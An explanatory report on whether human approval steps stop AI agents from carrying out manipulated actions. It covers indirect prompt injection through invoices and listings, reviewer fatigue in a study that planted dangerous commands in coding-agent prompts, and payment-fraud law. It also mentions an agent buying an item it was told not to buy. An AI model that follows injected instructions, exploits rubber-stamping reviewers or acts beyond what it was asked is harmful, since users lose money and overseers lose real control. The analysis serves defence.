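# Does human approval protect against AI agents that propose manipulated actions?

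## What an approval step can and cannot stop

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user by calling tools, such as a payment service, a browser or a command line. A large language model reads the user's request, picks a tool, reads what the tool returns and picks the next one. Some calls only fetch information, but others, called write actions, change something outside the conversation. They might make a payment, send a message or delete a file. Because write actions can be hard to undo, many developers add an approval step before them. The system shows the proposed action to a human reviewer, often the agent's own user, and waits for them to allow or refuse it.

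AI agents are usually allowed to read data freely but must ask before changing it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents with simulated customers, uses a bank policy of this kind. Once the agent has identified the customer, it may look up balances, loans and recent transactions without asking. Before any action that updates the database, it must list the details and obtain a clear "yes". The rule covers nine tools, including those for transferring money to other people's accounts, making loan payments and freezing cards.

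Deployed systems have approval rules with more exceptions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes coding agents that help scientists run computing workflows. The agents can read logs, query documentation and edit files in the user's own project directories without approval. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always requires approval, because an unapproved change to the agent's own configuration could loosen its permissions. Every workflow submission also requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

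### How outsiders influence what an agent proposes

An approval step would mostly guard against mistakes if only the user could influence the agent, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that other people can influence it too. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for an attack in which someone places instructions in content that the model will later read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built for the purpose. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch of authority, in which the source of the content has no right to direct the system but gains influence through material that the agent had a legitimate reason to open.

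The weakness comes from how language models take in text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out that many applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in a single context, with no reliable way to keep the two apart. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that such measures add a distinction the technology does not inherently make. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated", unlike SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

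The NCSC suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The rest of the story comes from University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*. The compiler had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not change. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, and the output overwrote the billing data.

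A confused deputy is a program that holds one party's authority and acts on the direction of someone who lacks it. An agent with access to a bank account fits this description if it follows instructions in an invoice, because it can move the user's money and whoever wrote the invoice cannot. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) makes the same comparison and adds that injections arrive through tools that read and target tools with side effects. A rule that lets the agent read freely but requires approval before it writes therefore does not keep injections out and can only block the actions they lead to.

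From this follows an argument about how much protection approval can give:

1. Without an approval step, whatever steers the agent's choice of action also determines what happens.
2. With one, no covered write action runs until a person has said yes, so the agent has lost the power to act alone.
3. The step comes after the agent has read the outside content and formed its proposal. It does not remove an outsider's influence over that proposal, which may reach the screen already manipulated.
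4. Against a manipulated proposal, protection then rests on the reviewer's judgement: whether this person, with this screen, recognises the proposal as harmful and refuses it.

The third step is easy to overlook because a confirmation screen looks the same whether the user or a stranger's web page prompted the action.

### Five conditions

For approval to stop a manipulated proposal, five things have to hold.

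1. The step is triggered. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), software outside the model scans the code that the agent has generated, finds any call to a sensitive tool and pauses. The agent resumes after explicit approval, or after automatic approval if someone has configured it that way. The bank policy of Singh and colleagues is weaker in this respect, since it consists of text in the model's own instructions and the pause depends on the model following them. Systems that first rate an action's risk have a further point of failure. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, advises against relying for that rating on a language model that has seen the same untrusted content, because the content could lead it to mark the request as low-risk.

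2. The screen shows the action that will run. If the agent composes the summary, an outsider who influences the agent may influence the summary as well. In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) a separate component, the mediator, builds the confirmation from the pending action itself. Each confirmation permits one execution of one unchanged action, and any alteration needs a new display and a new approval.

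3. The reviewer has the facts to judge it. A screen can display an account number with perfect accuracy and still leave the reader with no idea whose account it is. AWS warns that a reviewer who sees only the proposed action, without the data sources or likely consequences, is performing a formality. Yet more explanation from the agent is not always the remedy. Greshake and colleagues describe the model as a layer between users and information that attackers can manipulate, for instance to produce a false summary of a document. The reviewer may need an independent check, meaning a comparison with a record that neither the agent nor the content it read could have altered.

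4. The reviewer attends. People's attention to a prompt declines when it appears again and again, an effect known as habituation. They may also accept what an automated system suggests even against available evidence, which is automation bias. Either can end in rubber-stamping, that is, approving without judging the particular request. AWS expects this result wherever every action goes to a human regardless of risk.

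5. The reviewer is free to refuse. Refusal has to be available on the screen, it has to stop the action, and its price must be one the reviewer can bear; someone whose whole job stalls until the request goes through has a strong reason to say yes. Silence matters here too. AWS recommends that a request nobody answers in time should normally end in a block, and in *Authorization Closure Graph* any reply other than an exact confirmation returns the user to ordinary conversation, with nothing authorised.

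Approval offers little protection if any one of these conditions is unmet. Care and excellent records don't help a reviewer much if the screen describes a different action from the one about to run. Each of the seven cases below tests one or more of the conditions. For example, the case of a payment assistant that reads an invoice with changed bank details mainly concerns the facts available to the reviewer, and an experiment in which 1,053 people approved a coding agent's commands concerns the reviewer's attention.

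### The arithmetic of approval

A simple model separates what the agent contributes to the danger from what the reviewer contributes:

chance of harm = chance of a harmful proposal × chance that the reviewer approves it

The second factor is the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful proposals that reviewers approve. The detection rate is the share they refuse, so the two rates add up to one.

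In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and the reviewer approves 20% of the harmful ones. The chance of harm per request is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or two harmful actions in the thousand, compared with ten without an approval step. Halving either the share of requests that are harmful or the share of those that the reviewer approves would reduce the two harmful actions to one.

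The average can mislead, though. Suppose that eight of the ten harmful proposals are obvious blunders, which the reviewer approves 5% of the time, and the other two are proposals that an attacker has manipulated to look routine, which the reviewer approves 80% of the time. The expected number of harmful actions is still two (8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.80), but the manipulated proposals now account for 1.6 of them. The reviewer detects 80% of the harmful proposals overall but only 20% of the manipulated ones. Anyone who tests an approval screen therefore has to specify which harmful proposals they used.

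If the same reviewer also wrongly refuses 2% of the 990 harmless requests, they block about 20 legitimate actions while stopping eight harmful ones. A reviewer who refused everything would stop every harmful action but make the agent useless, so a detection rate means little without the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless proposals that go through. The rarity of harmful requests also helps explain rubber-stamping. Someone who approves all 1,000 requests unread will be right 99% of the time, so daily experience will give them little reason to start reading.

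If the NCSC is right that prompt injection has no complete cure, the first factor will not reach zero. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice to reduce both the risk and the impact instead of hoping for a fix. The formula leaves out impact, which designers can limit separately. For example, the bank policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* caps the amount of each transfer, which limits the loss from any one mistaken approval.

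So far each harmful proposal has had one chance, but an agent may propose an action again after a refusal. If the reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request with probability q, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one approval in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When a reviewer catches nine harmful requests in ten, q is 10%, and someone who can make the same request appear repeatedly has a 19% chance of success with two tries, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

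The 41% figure assumes that a reviewer's repeated decisions are independent, but real reviewers will depart from this assumption in both directions. A person who refused a payment because the account looked wrong will probably refuse it again for the same reason, so repeating the request adds little to the chance of approval. A person who is tired, or who mistakes the repeated request for a software fault, may become more likely to approve, which would make 41% too low.

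A cap on repeated requests helps in either situation because it fixes n. If the system denies everything after the second request, the reviewer with a 10% error rate has at most a 19% chance of making an error, however many times the agent asks. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, with an assumed reviewer as the only barrier to a fully compromised model, severe unauthorised actions occurred in 17.3% of episodes under a cap of one request, 37.4% under a cap of two, 73.2% under a cap of four and 100% with no cap. A cap will also stop some legitimate tasks halfway when they need several approvals.

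### The best case for approval

The approval step can still catch ordinary mistakes, and much of what agents get wrong involves no attacker. When Aljumaily and colleagues ran a small open-weights model (1.5 billion parameters) on tasks that contained no injected instructions, it made unauthorised calls in 40% of episodes; a larger model of 7 billion parameters made none. In the banking tasks of *τ-Emotion-Bench*, calls to a valid tool with incorrect values made up 17.2% of the faults that an automated judge found in failed attempts. A user who asked for a summary of last month's spending needs no expertise to refuse a request to freeze a card, and neither does a user who asked to transfer 500 and sees a request to transfer 5,000.

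Human review also stops some attacks. In the same simulation, an attacker with a single try succeeded 63% of the time against an undefended agent and 18% of the time when human review was the only defence. The simulated reviewer initially catches 90% of harmful requests, but fatigue and repetition lower that rate. The starting rate was assumed rather than measured, so the drop in successful attacks indicates how much a good reviewer would help, but not how many reviewers are that good.

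An approval step also gives the user time to check a proposed action. An agent can go from reading an email to paying a bill in seconds, but if it must wait for approval, the user can first phone the supplier or ask a colleague. AWS describes arrangements in which a request waits for minutes or hours, passes to a second person if the first is unavailable, or needs several people to agree. Such delays matter little for a large payment but would be intolerable for every file edit, which is one reason designers reserve the strictest approval for a few kinds of action.

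Approval also leaves a record of who decided. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, and the times of the request and the response. An organisation can use this log to reconstruct what happened and to check whether reviewers are reading the requests. If hundreds of approvals each arrive a second or two after the request, the reviewers probably aren't reading them. The log cannot reverse a payment, and it does not prove that the reviewer understood the request.

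## A payment assistant and an invoice with changed bank details

The following example is hypothetical. Nadia owns a small furniture workshop in the euro area and buys her oak from Halder Timber, which she has paid many times. An invoice for 18,400 euros arrives by email, for a delivery she remembers and at the price she agreed. She tells her payment assistant to pay it. She does not know that a fraudster has replaced Halder's account number on the invoice with one he controls and left everything else unchanged.

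The assistant reads the invoice, fills in a transfer and asks for approval. The table compares the approval screen with the invoice and with Halder's real details.

| Field | Approval screen | Invoice | Halder's real details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to | Halder Timber | Halder Timber | Halder Timber |
| Account ending in | 7731 | 7731 | 2054 |
| Amount | €18,400.00 | €18,400.00 | €18,400.00 |
| Reference | Invoice 2091 | Invoice 2091 | Invoice 2091 |

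Nadia carefully compares the invoice with the approval screen line by line, and every line matches because the assistant copied the transfer details from the invoice. By comparing them, she can only check whether the assistant copied correctly. The fraud shows up in the last column, but that information is in neither document, so she approves the transfer and the money goes to the fraudster.

Only one of the five conditions for approval to work fails in this case. Nadia lacked a fact she needed, Halder's real account number.

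The invoice contains a false account number but no instruction, so this isn't indirect prompt injection either, and a filter that searches documents for instructions would find nothing. The proposal is still manipulated, because someone other than Nadia chose where the money would go.

An invoice could also contain instructions for the agent. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a July 2026 article from a company that sells payment checks to businesses, describes a hypothetical invoice with a note telling the agent to update the supplier's bank details and pay quickly. The agent has permission to do both, and the first warning comes when the real supplier asks for its money. This case is worse than Nadia's in one respect, because the agent also changes the record that someone might later check the payment against.

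### When the user asked only for a summary

Suppose instead that Nadia had asked the assistant to summarise the invoice, and it asked her to approve a transfer of 18,400 euros. She would not need to know Halder's account number to see that something was wrong, because summarising an invoice requires no payment. She could refuse for that reason alone, even if the account number were correct.

Her memory of what she requested therefore works as an independent check against an unrequested payment, because the fraudster cannot change it. The check is much weaker against a requested payment with one false detail. The payment on the screen matches the one she expected in type, supplier, amount and purpose, and differs only in the account number, which she never had in mind.

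Software can use the same distinction. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. He proposes that the agent's provider turn each request into limits that other companies' systems can read, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts. The retailer would then check the purchase against the limits and block it, without anyone having to notice the problem at the checkout. For Nadia's summary, the limit would be "no payments". For her real request, a limit such as "pay Halder Timber up to 18,400 euros" would allow the fraudulent transfer unless it also fixed the account number, taken from a source other than the invoice.

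Many cases fall between these two. *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes how manipulated listings or reviews steer shopping agents towards extra items, inflated quantities or a look-alike product from a false seller. A user who wanted one item can see that the basket holds three. Recognising the false seller is harder, because the user asked for the product and may never have heard of the real seller.

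### Which fields the customer can judge

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Banking Done Right*, describe a working assistant with a payment flow much like the one in the example. The assistant, Ryt AI, is the main interface of Ryt Bank, a licensed bank in Malaysia, and they report more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. A customer can type a request in everyday language or submit a picture of a bill, invoice or chat that contains the payment details. *Banking Done Right* compares this with conventional banking apps, where a transfer typically takes five to eight screens and 30 to 45 seconds.

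A payment request goes through these steps:

1. A guardrail model screens the input for prohibited content and for attempts to manipulate the system.
2. A second model classifies the request as a payment and passes it to the payment agent.
3. The payment agent extracts five fields: the recipient's name, the bank, the account number (or a phone number or other identifier), the amount, and the reference or purpose. If something is missing or ambiguous, it asks.
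4. A validator checks that the fields make sense, for instance that the amount is above zero and the bank exists.
5. The bank's own systems check the balance and the transaction limits and screen for money laundering.
6. The customer sees a summary and chooses to approve, decline or edit it. Malaysian rules require a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a password, once a transfer to another person or the day's total exceeds 250 ringgit. For a payment to a merchant, only the size of the single payment counts.

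A customer can judge some of the five fields from memory. Nadia knows whom she meant to pay and roughly how much she owes, so a wrong name or an extra zero would stand out. She also knows she ordered timber, so she can probably judge at least that part of the reference. She might notice if a local supplier's bank were in another country, but she is less likely to spot other changes to the bank's name, because few customers remember where their suppliers bank. She can't judge the account number unless she knows it by heart or looks it up. Yet that number determines where the money goes, and the familiar name above it may make it look safer than it is.

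The steps before the summary might not catch Nadia's invoice. The fraudster's account number is well formed, his bank exists and the amount is above zero. The guardrail model screens for content such as violence, hate speech and requests to reveal its instructions. The money-laundering screen might stop the payment if the fraudster's account were already under suspicion. Otherwise, only the customer's confirmation could stop it. Chua and colleagues credit the validator, the guardrails and the customer's confirmation with keeping the model's own errors out of transfers. This is plausible, because customers can often spot an error in a payment they have just described. The adversarial tests they name are jailbreak attempts and probes for the hidden prompt, neither of which resembles an honest customer submitting a falsified bill.

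Ryt AI also discards the conversation and the extracted fields when a session ends. This protects privacy but leaves the assistant itself with no record of the account on last month's invoice. The bank has the payment history, and Ryt AI can pay saved and recent recipients. If a customer tells it to pay a saved supplier without giving it the invoice, the money would go to the stored account, even if the invoice shows a different one.

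### Checks that do not rely on the invoice

The simplest independent check compares the invoice with a stored supplier record. Nadia's records show that she has always paid Halder at the account ending in 2054. Software that compares that number with the one on the invoice would flag the difference, even on a Friday evening when she is tired. It can't help with a new supplier, who has no stored record. It also can't tell fraud from an ordinary change of bank, so someone still has to find out why the number changed.

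In Eftsure's hypothetical case, the agent could change the record, so the comparison would have found a match. The comparison should also run outside the agent, because a "matches your records" message gives the approver little assurance if the agent wrote it. Eftsure recommends keeping checks on payee, amount and timing outside both the agent and the workflow it runs. Eftsure sells such checks and so has an interest in recommending them, but the reasoning holds regardless.

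Nadia can phone Halder to ask about the changed account number. Eftsure advises businesses to confirm every new payee and every change of bank details through a separate channel, whether the request came from a person, an email, an invoice or an agent. Nadia should take Halder's phone number from an old contract or her own contacts, because whoever altered the account number on the invoice could also have altered the phone number. She should ask Halder to read out its account number, because a busy clerk may simply say yes if she reads out the new one and asks whether it is right.

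A call that someone else arranges offers much less protection. Eftsure describes a fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024, in which an employee joined a video call where the apparent chief financial officer and several colleagues were all AI-generated fakes. The employee approved 15 transfers worth about 25 million US dollars.

Calls take time, so it makes sense to make them only when account details change. Suppose a business pays 400 supplier invoices a year, and checking them against its stored records shows that eight have different account details. Eight calls are manageable, but calling about all 400 would soon become a formality.

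Banks can also check whether the payee's name matches the account. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the payee's bank, which looks up the account holder and reports whether the name matches. Nadia's payment names Halder Timber, but the account belongs to someone else, so the check should report a mismatch before she approves. This is the only check in the list that works without a previous payment and requires her only to read the result.

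Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation, euro-area providers have had to offer this check on euro transfers since 9 October 2025, and providers in other member states must do so by 9 July 2027, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*. Businesses that submit many payments as one batch may opt out, so a payment run prepared by an agent could go through without the check. The pending Payment Services Regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers, probably between May and July 2029. The UK already has a similar service, as Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) mentions. The largest British banks introduced this service, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and the Payment Systems Regulator later required most other payment firms to join.

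Under both the EU and the UK rules, a mismatch produces a warning, and the payer can still go ahead. Payers may be tempted to do so because harmless mismatches are common, for instance when a company trades under one name and banks under another. Nadia might well conclude that Halder's account is in the owner's name. A match shows only that a name and an account number belong together. If both came from the invoice, it cannot show that they belong to the company she wanted to pay. The check is strongest when the user takes the name from their own records and the bank, rather than the agent, displays the result.

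A delay before the first payment to a new account helps only if someone uses the time to call the supplier, or if the bank spots the recipient's account in other frauds. Halder is unlikely to raise the alarm during a delay of a few hours, since it will not miss the money until the invoice is overdue. The pending EU regulation uses delays for related purposes. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in its April 2026 compromise text, requires a customer who raises a spending limit remotely to wait four hours before the increase takes effect, unless they have changed or switched off the delay beforehand.

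Adding a second approver can make the safeguard stronger. If two people each miss a fraudulent payment 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if Nadia and her bookkeeper both compare the screen with the invoice, he will find what she found, and his approval will add almost no protection. The 4% is realistic only if the second person looks at different evidence, for example by checking the supplier record while the first checks the delivery.

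In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about 1.5 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after several authorised signers approved a transfer that their screens misrepresented. Requiring several approvals gave little protection because the signers all relied on a false display.

Amount limits reduce the loss but don't detect manipulation. The Council's text would require providers to offer customers a maximum per payment or per period, and to refuse any payment above it. A limit of 5,000 euros would block Nadia's transfer, but it would also block a genuine payment for the same timber. Since she believes the invoice, she would probably raise the limit. Having to do so would at least interrupt her, and the four-hour wait would leave time for a call. Limits work better against smaller payments that she never asked for, because she has no reason to raise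 the limit for those. Hogan Lovells suggests setting limits per device, per credential and per agent provider as well as per account, since an agent can make many small payments very quickly.

In Nadia's case, it takes the least work to compare the account with the supplier record, have the bank check the name, and then call Halder if either check shows a difference. For a new supplier, the call has to come first because there is no record to compare the account with.

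### A code tied to the amount and the payee

An existing EU rule did not protect Nadia, although it sounds as if it should have. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication, which means that a customer paying online must normally prove their identity with two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a registered phone. For remote payments, the authentication must also link the transaction to a specific amount and payee, which is known as dynamic linking. The pending regulation keeps this requirement.

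In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The bank receives a payment order with an amount A and a payee account P.
2. It shows A and P to the customer.
3. When the customer approves, the system produces an authentication code that is valid only for that pair. One can write it as code = f(secret, A, P), where the secret is known only to the bank and the customer's device.
4. Before it pays, the bank checks the code against the order. If anyone has changed the amount or the account in the meantime, the code no longer fits and the bank rejects the payment.

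In the example, the fraudster's account is already in the order at step 1. The bank shows it, Nadia approves it, and the code correctly confirms a payment of 18,400 euros to the account ending in 7731. Step 4 would have stopped the payment if Nadia had approved a transfer to the account ending in 2054 and the fraudster had then substituted his own. The rule guarantees that the bank carries out the payment she approved, but it doesn't cover how the account number got into the order.

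Later cases describe approval screens that software builds from the pending action, and these have this same strength and limit. So does a provision in the Council's text on payment initiation services, firms that start payments from a customer's account at another bank. It prohibits them from modifying the amount, the payee or any other feature of a transaction, but an assistant that accurately copies a false account number does not modify any of these.

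Dynamic linking also depends on customers reading what the bank shows them. A 2008 laboratory study by AlZomai and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology, *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems*, suggests that many do not, or at least not digit by digit. Participants used a simulated online bank that texted them a code and the destination account number for each transfer. In some transfers, the researchers changed the account number in the message, as if an attacker had redirected the payment. Participants failed to notice the change in 21% of cases when at least five digits differed, and in 61% when only one did.

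The study is from 2008 and concerns text-message codes, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to today's banking apps, let alone to AI agents. The participants also weren't risking their own money, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at home. Still, their task was easier than Nadia's. They had the correct number and would have noticed the change if they had paid attention. Nadia could compare every digit on her screen with the invoice and still find nothing. A better display might have helped the participants, but Nadia needed a different source of information.

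If people overlook differences between the screen and the document, software should compare the two and highlight any mismatch. Highlighting doesn't help when the two agree because one was copied from the other, so the software also needs a trustworthy third number to compare them with. Automatically checking payments against a stored supplier record addresses both problems. Habituation can make people overlook more differences, but even a reader who wasn't habituated would have approved this invoice.

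### Who bears the loss

Nadia's approval makes it harder for her to get a refund once the money has gone. Under the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, if a thief pays from her account without her consent, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. PSD2 gives no comparable refund for a payment she authorised, even if someone tricked her into it. She saw and confirmed the amount and the account, so the payment was most likely authorised, and she bears the loss unless she can recover the money from the fraudster.

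The main exception is that her bank has to refund her if it failed to carry out the name check properly and the money went to the wrong account as a result. If the bank warned her about a mismatch and she carried on, it has met its obligation. The exception covers only transfers to which the check already applies. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* notes that the current EU rules bind only some firms, and only for certain types of bank transfer.

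The pending regulation softens but keeps the distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments. In the preamble of the April 2026 text, the Council of the European Union accepts that a customer may authorise a payment "on manipulated premises" and concludes that refunds can no longer be limited to unauthorised payments. It also rejects a general right to a refund after fraud, reasoning that this would cost payment firms too much and might make customers less careful. As a compromise, the regulation would give a refund right to consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their own bank. According to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the customer must report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and a bank that alleges gross negligence must prove it.

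None of this would help Nadia, because the fraudster posed as her supplier, not her bank, and she paid as a business. René Repasi, who led Parliament's work on the regulation, said in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* that banks must share more of the burden "if they fail to do their part", but Nadia's bank may have done its part.

The new rules are also not yet law. The Council adopted its position in late October 2026, and The Paypers gives 14 December as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. If the rules are published in early 2027, the refund rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

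The UK treats victims of this kind of fraud more generously. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse people deceived into sending money to a fraudster, which is known as authorised push payment fraud. The scheme covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100. The sending firm can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, for example in ignoring a specific warning, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

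If Nadia's workshop were a small enough British business and she had paid the equivalent sum in pounds to another UK account, she would probably get most of it back. The scheme covers only domestic payments, so it would not cover a transfer in euros to an account abroad. The same mistake can therefore cost her £100 or the full amount, depending on where she and the fraudster have their accounts.

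AI agents make it harder to tell what the payer authorised. Hogan Lovells points out that an agent's instruction can be technically valid, with the right credentials and the right account, even though the user never wanted that purchase from that seller. If no one confirmed the payment, the user can say the agent acted without being asked, and the bank may have to refund a payment that looked normal. Dishonest customers could make the same claim about goods they have received and kept. Hogan Lovells suggests legislation may be needed to divide the losses more fairly between consumers, merchants and financial institutions.

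The Council's text adds a provision that treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party started or modified it without the user's consent. Someone who manipulates an agent into making a payment has arguably done that. The argument is much weaker for Nadia, because the fraudster altered an invoice before any payment order existed and she then approved the order herself. It would be stronger for a user whose agent was asked only to summarise an invoice but paid it with no approval step. It is unsettled how courts will treat such cases.

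Better records would help establish what happened. In Luitel's shirt example, the retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service each hold accurate records, but nothing links the charge to the task the user set. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates records of the limits a user approved and of the information each participant received, but according to Luitel, it does not determine who bears the loss. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of their actions, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

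Complete records would mostly help Nadia's bank. They would show that she asked for the payment, that the screen displayed the account ending in 7731, and that she pressed "approve". An approval step can therefore leave a user worse off in a dispute than no approval step if it makes them responsible for a fact they could not check. A provider that wants the customer's approval to settle who bears the loss has good reason to put the supplier record and the name check on the approval screen.

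## An experiment with 1,053 people approving a coding agent's commands

Nadia read her approval screen carefully, but the fact she needed was not on it. In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, most reviewers approved a dangerous command even though their screens showed it in full.

The study concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not in their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt,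 and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command, a detection rate of 13.6% and an unsafe approval rate of 86.4%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who performed like these testers would approve eight or nine of the ten harmful requests in the earlier hypothetical example, instead of two. Anthropic's automated check, the subject of the next case, blocked 89% of the same commands.

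With this many testers, chance alone would move the result by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether other reviewers in other settings would behave the same way.

Even early in the session, about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command, and repetition within the session can't explain most of those approvals. The testers must have already been inclined to approve commands when they started, or the set-up must have encouraged them to.

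The decline could have two causes. If the dangerous prompt's position was random, testers became less attentive as the session went on. But if people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, the late group would also contain more people who would have approved the command at any point. Anthropic does not report how it chose the position, or how many testers saw the prompt early and how many saw it late.

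### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many users approve by reflex, a problem it calls approval fatigue and described in an earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But the approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading. As Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too.

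Suppose an agent asks to run 10,000 commands, of which ten are harmful and another 290 are harmless but not what the user wants. A careful reviewer refuses all 300 and has an approval rate of 97%. A careless reviewer refuses the 290 harmless ones but only one of the ten harmful ones, and has an approval rate of 97.09%. The rates are almost identical, even though the careless reviewer approved nine harmful commands.

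Anthropic also compares the prompts with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But attention isn't the only difference between plans and commands. Plans are easier to read and come before the agent has done much work, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a better one. Plans may also be wrong more often.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People seem to watch mainly whether the agent is doing what they asked, and a plan shows that better than a single command does.

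The planted command avoids the ambiguity because the researchers know in advance that approving it is a mistake, whatever share of ordinary prompts a person approves. The ambiguity also matters for systems that learn from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that tools account for the possibility that repeated approval reflects fatigue rather than preference. A tool that turned 50 quick approvals into a standing permission, a rule that lets a class of actions run without further approval, might be authorizing actions the user had approved without paying attention.

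### How far the result carries

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A developer who could lose a week of work might have looked harder. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, tested how much stakes matter in an online experiment with 1,236 participants. Security pop-ups asked whether to display a message, and participants were supposed to accept only messages signed by the University of Bonn. Some participants earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole sum if they accepted a message from an unknown signer. They made wrong decisions 12 to 14 percentage points less often than participants with no money at stake. An improvement of that size would still leave most of Anthropic's testers approving the command, though higher stakes, such as a production database, might have a larger effect.

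Knowing about the evaluation, by contrast, probably made the testers more careful, as people tend to be when someone is watching. But they may have thought the vendor was judging their speed or their code, which would have given them a reason to get past the prompts quickly.

It is also unclear how many testers understood what they approved. The announcement calls the command clearly dangerous but does not list the commands used. It describes the participants as professional testers in the text but as paid developers in the chart caption. The results do not distinguish people who read the command and did not recognise the danger from people who never read it. Asking each tester afterwards what the prompt had said would have helped to separate the two groups.

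If most participants could have recognised the danger, the result reflects inattention more than disguise, because the command was visible and nobody had made it look routine. The 13.6% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a manipulated proposal that resembles ordinary work.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the figures in an announcement that its automated check would replace most prompts by default, and a poor human result supports that decision. The announcement was not peer reviewed and does not include a full protocol. Still, at least one outside critic found the human result believable. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that constant requests for approval will not produce safe behaviour. His doubts are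 about the company's claims on prompt injection, for which he wants more independent confirmation.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support from outside the company. It asked about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they support the direction of Anthropic's finding but not its exact size. They do suggest that an employer can't assume that developers who review code carefully also approve actions carefully.

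### Habituation

Attention to a pop-up can fall within minutes. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) showed online workers the same dialog box repeatedly and asked them to answer it as many times as they could. After a set number of repetitions, the text in the box changed to an instruction to click "No" to finish early. With an ordinary box, the proportion of people who did so the first time the new text appeared was a third as high after the most repetitions as after the fewest.

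Busse and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with the original software, then ran their own version with money at stake. The table shows the share of participants who responded to the changed text, calculated from the counts they report for both studies. The "swipe" box unlocked its "Yes" button only after the user moved the cursor across the text.

| Repetitions before the change | Ordinary box, 2014 | Ordinary box, 2019 | Swipe box, 2014 | Swipe box, 2019 |
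|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

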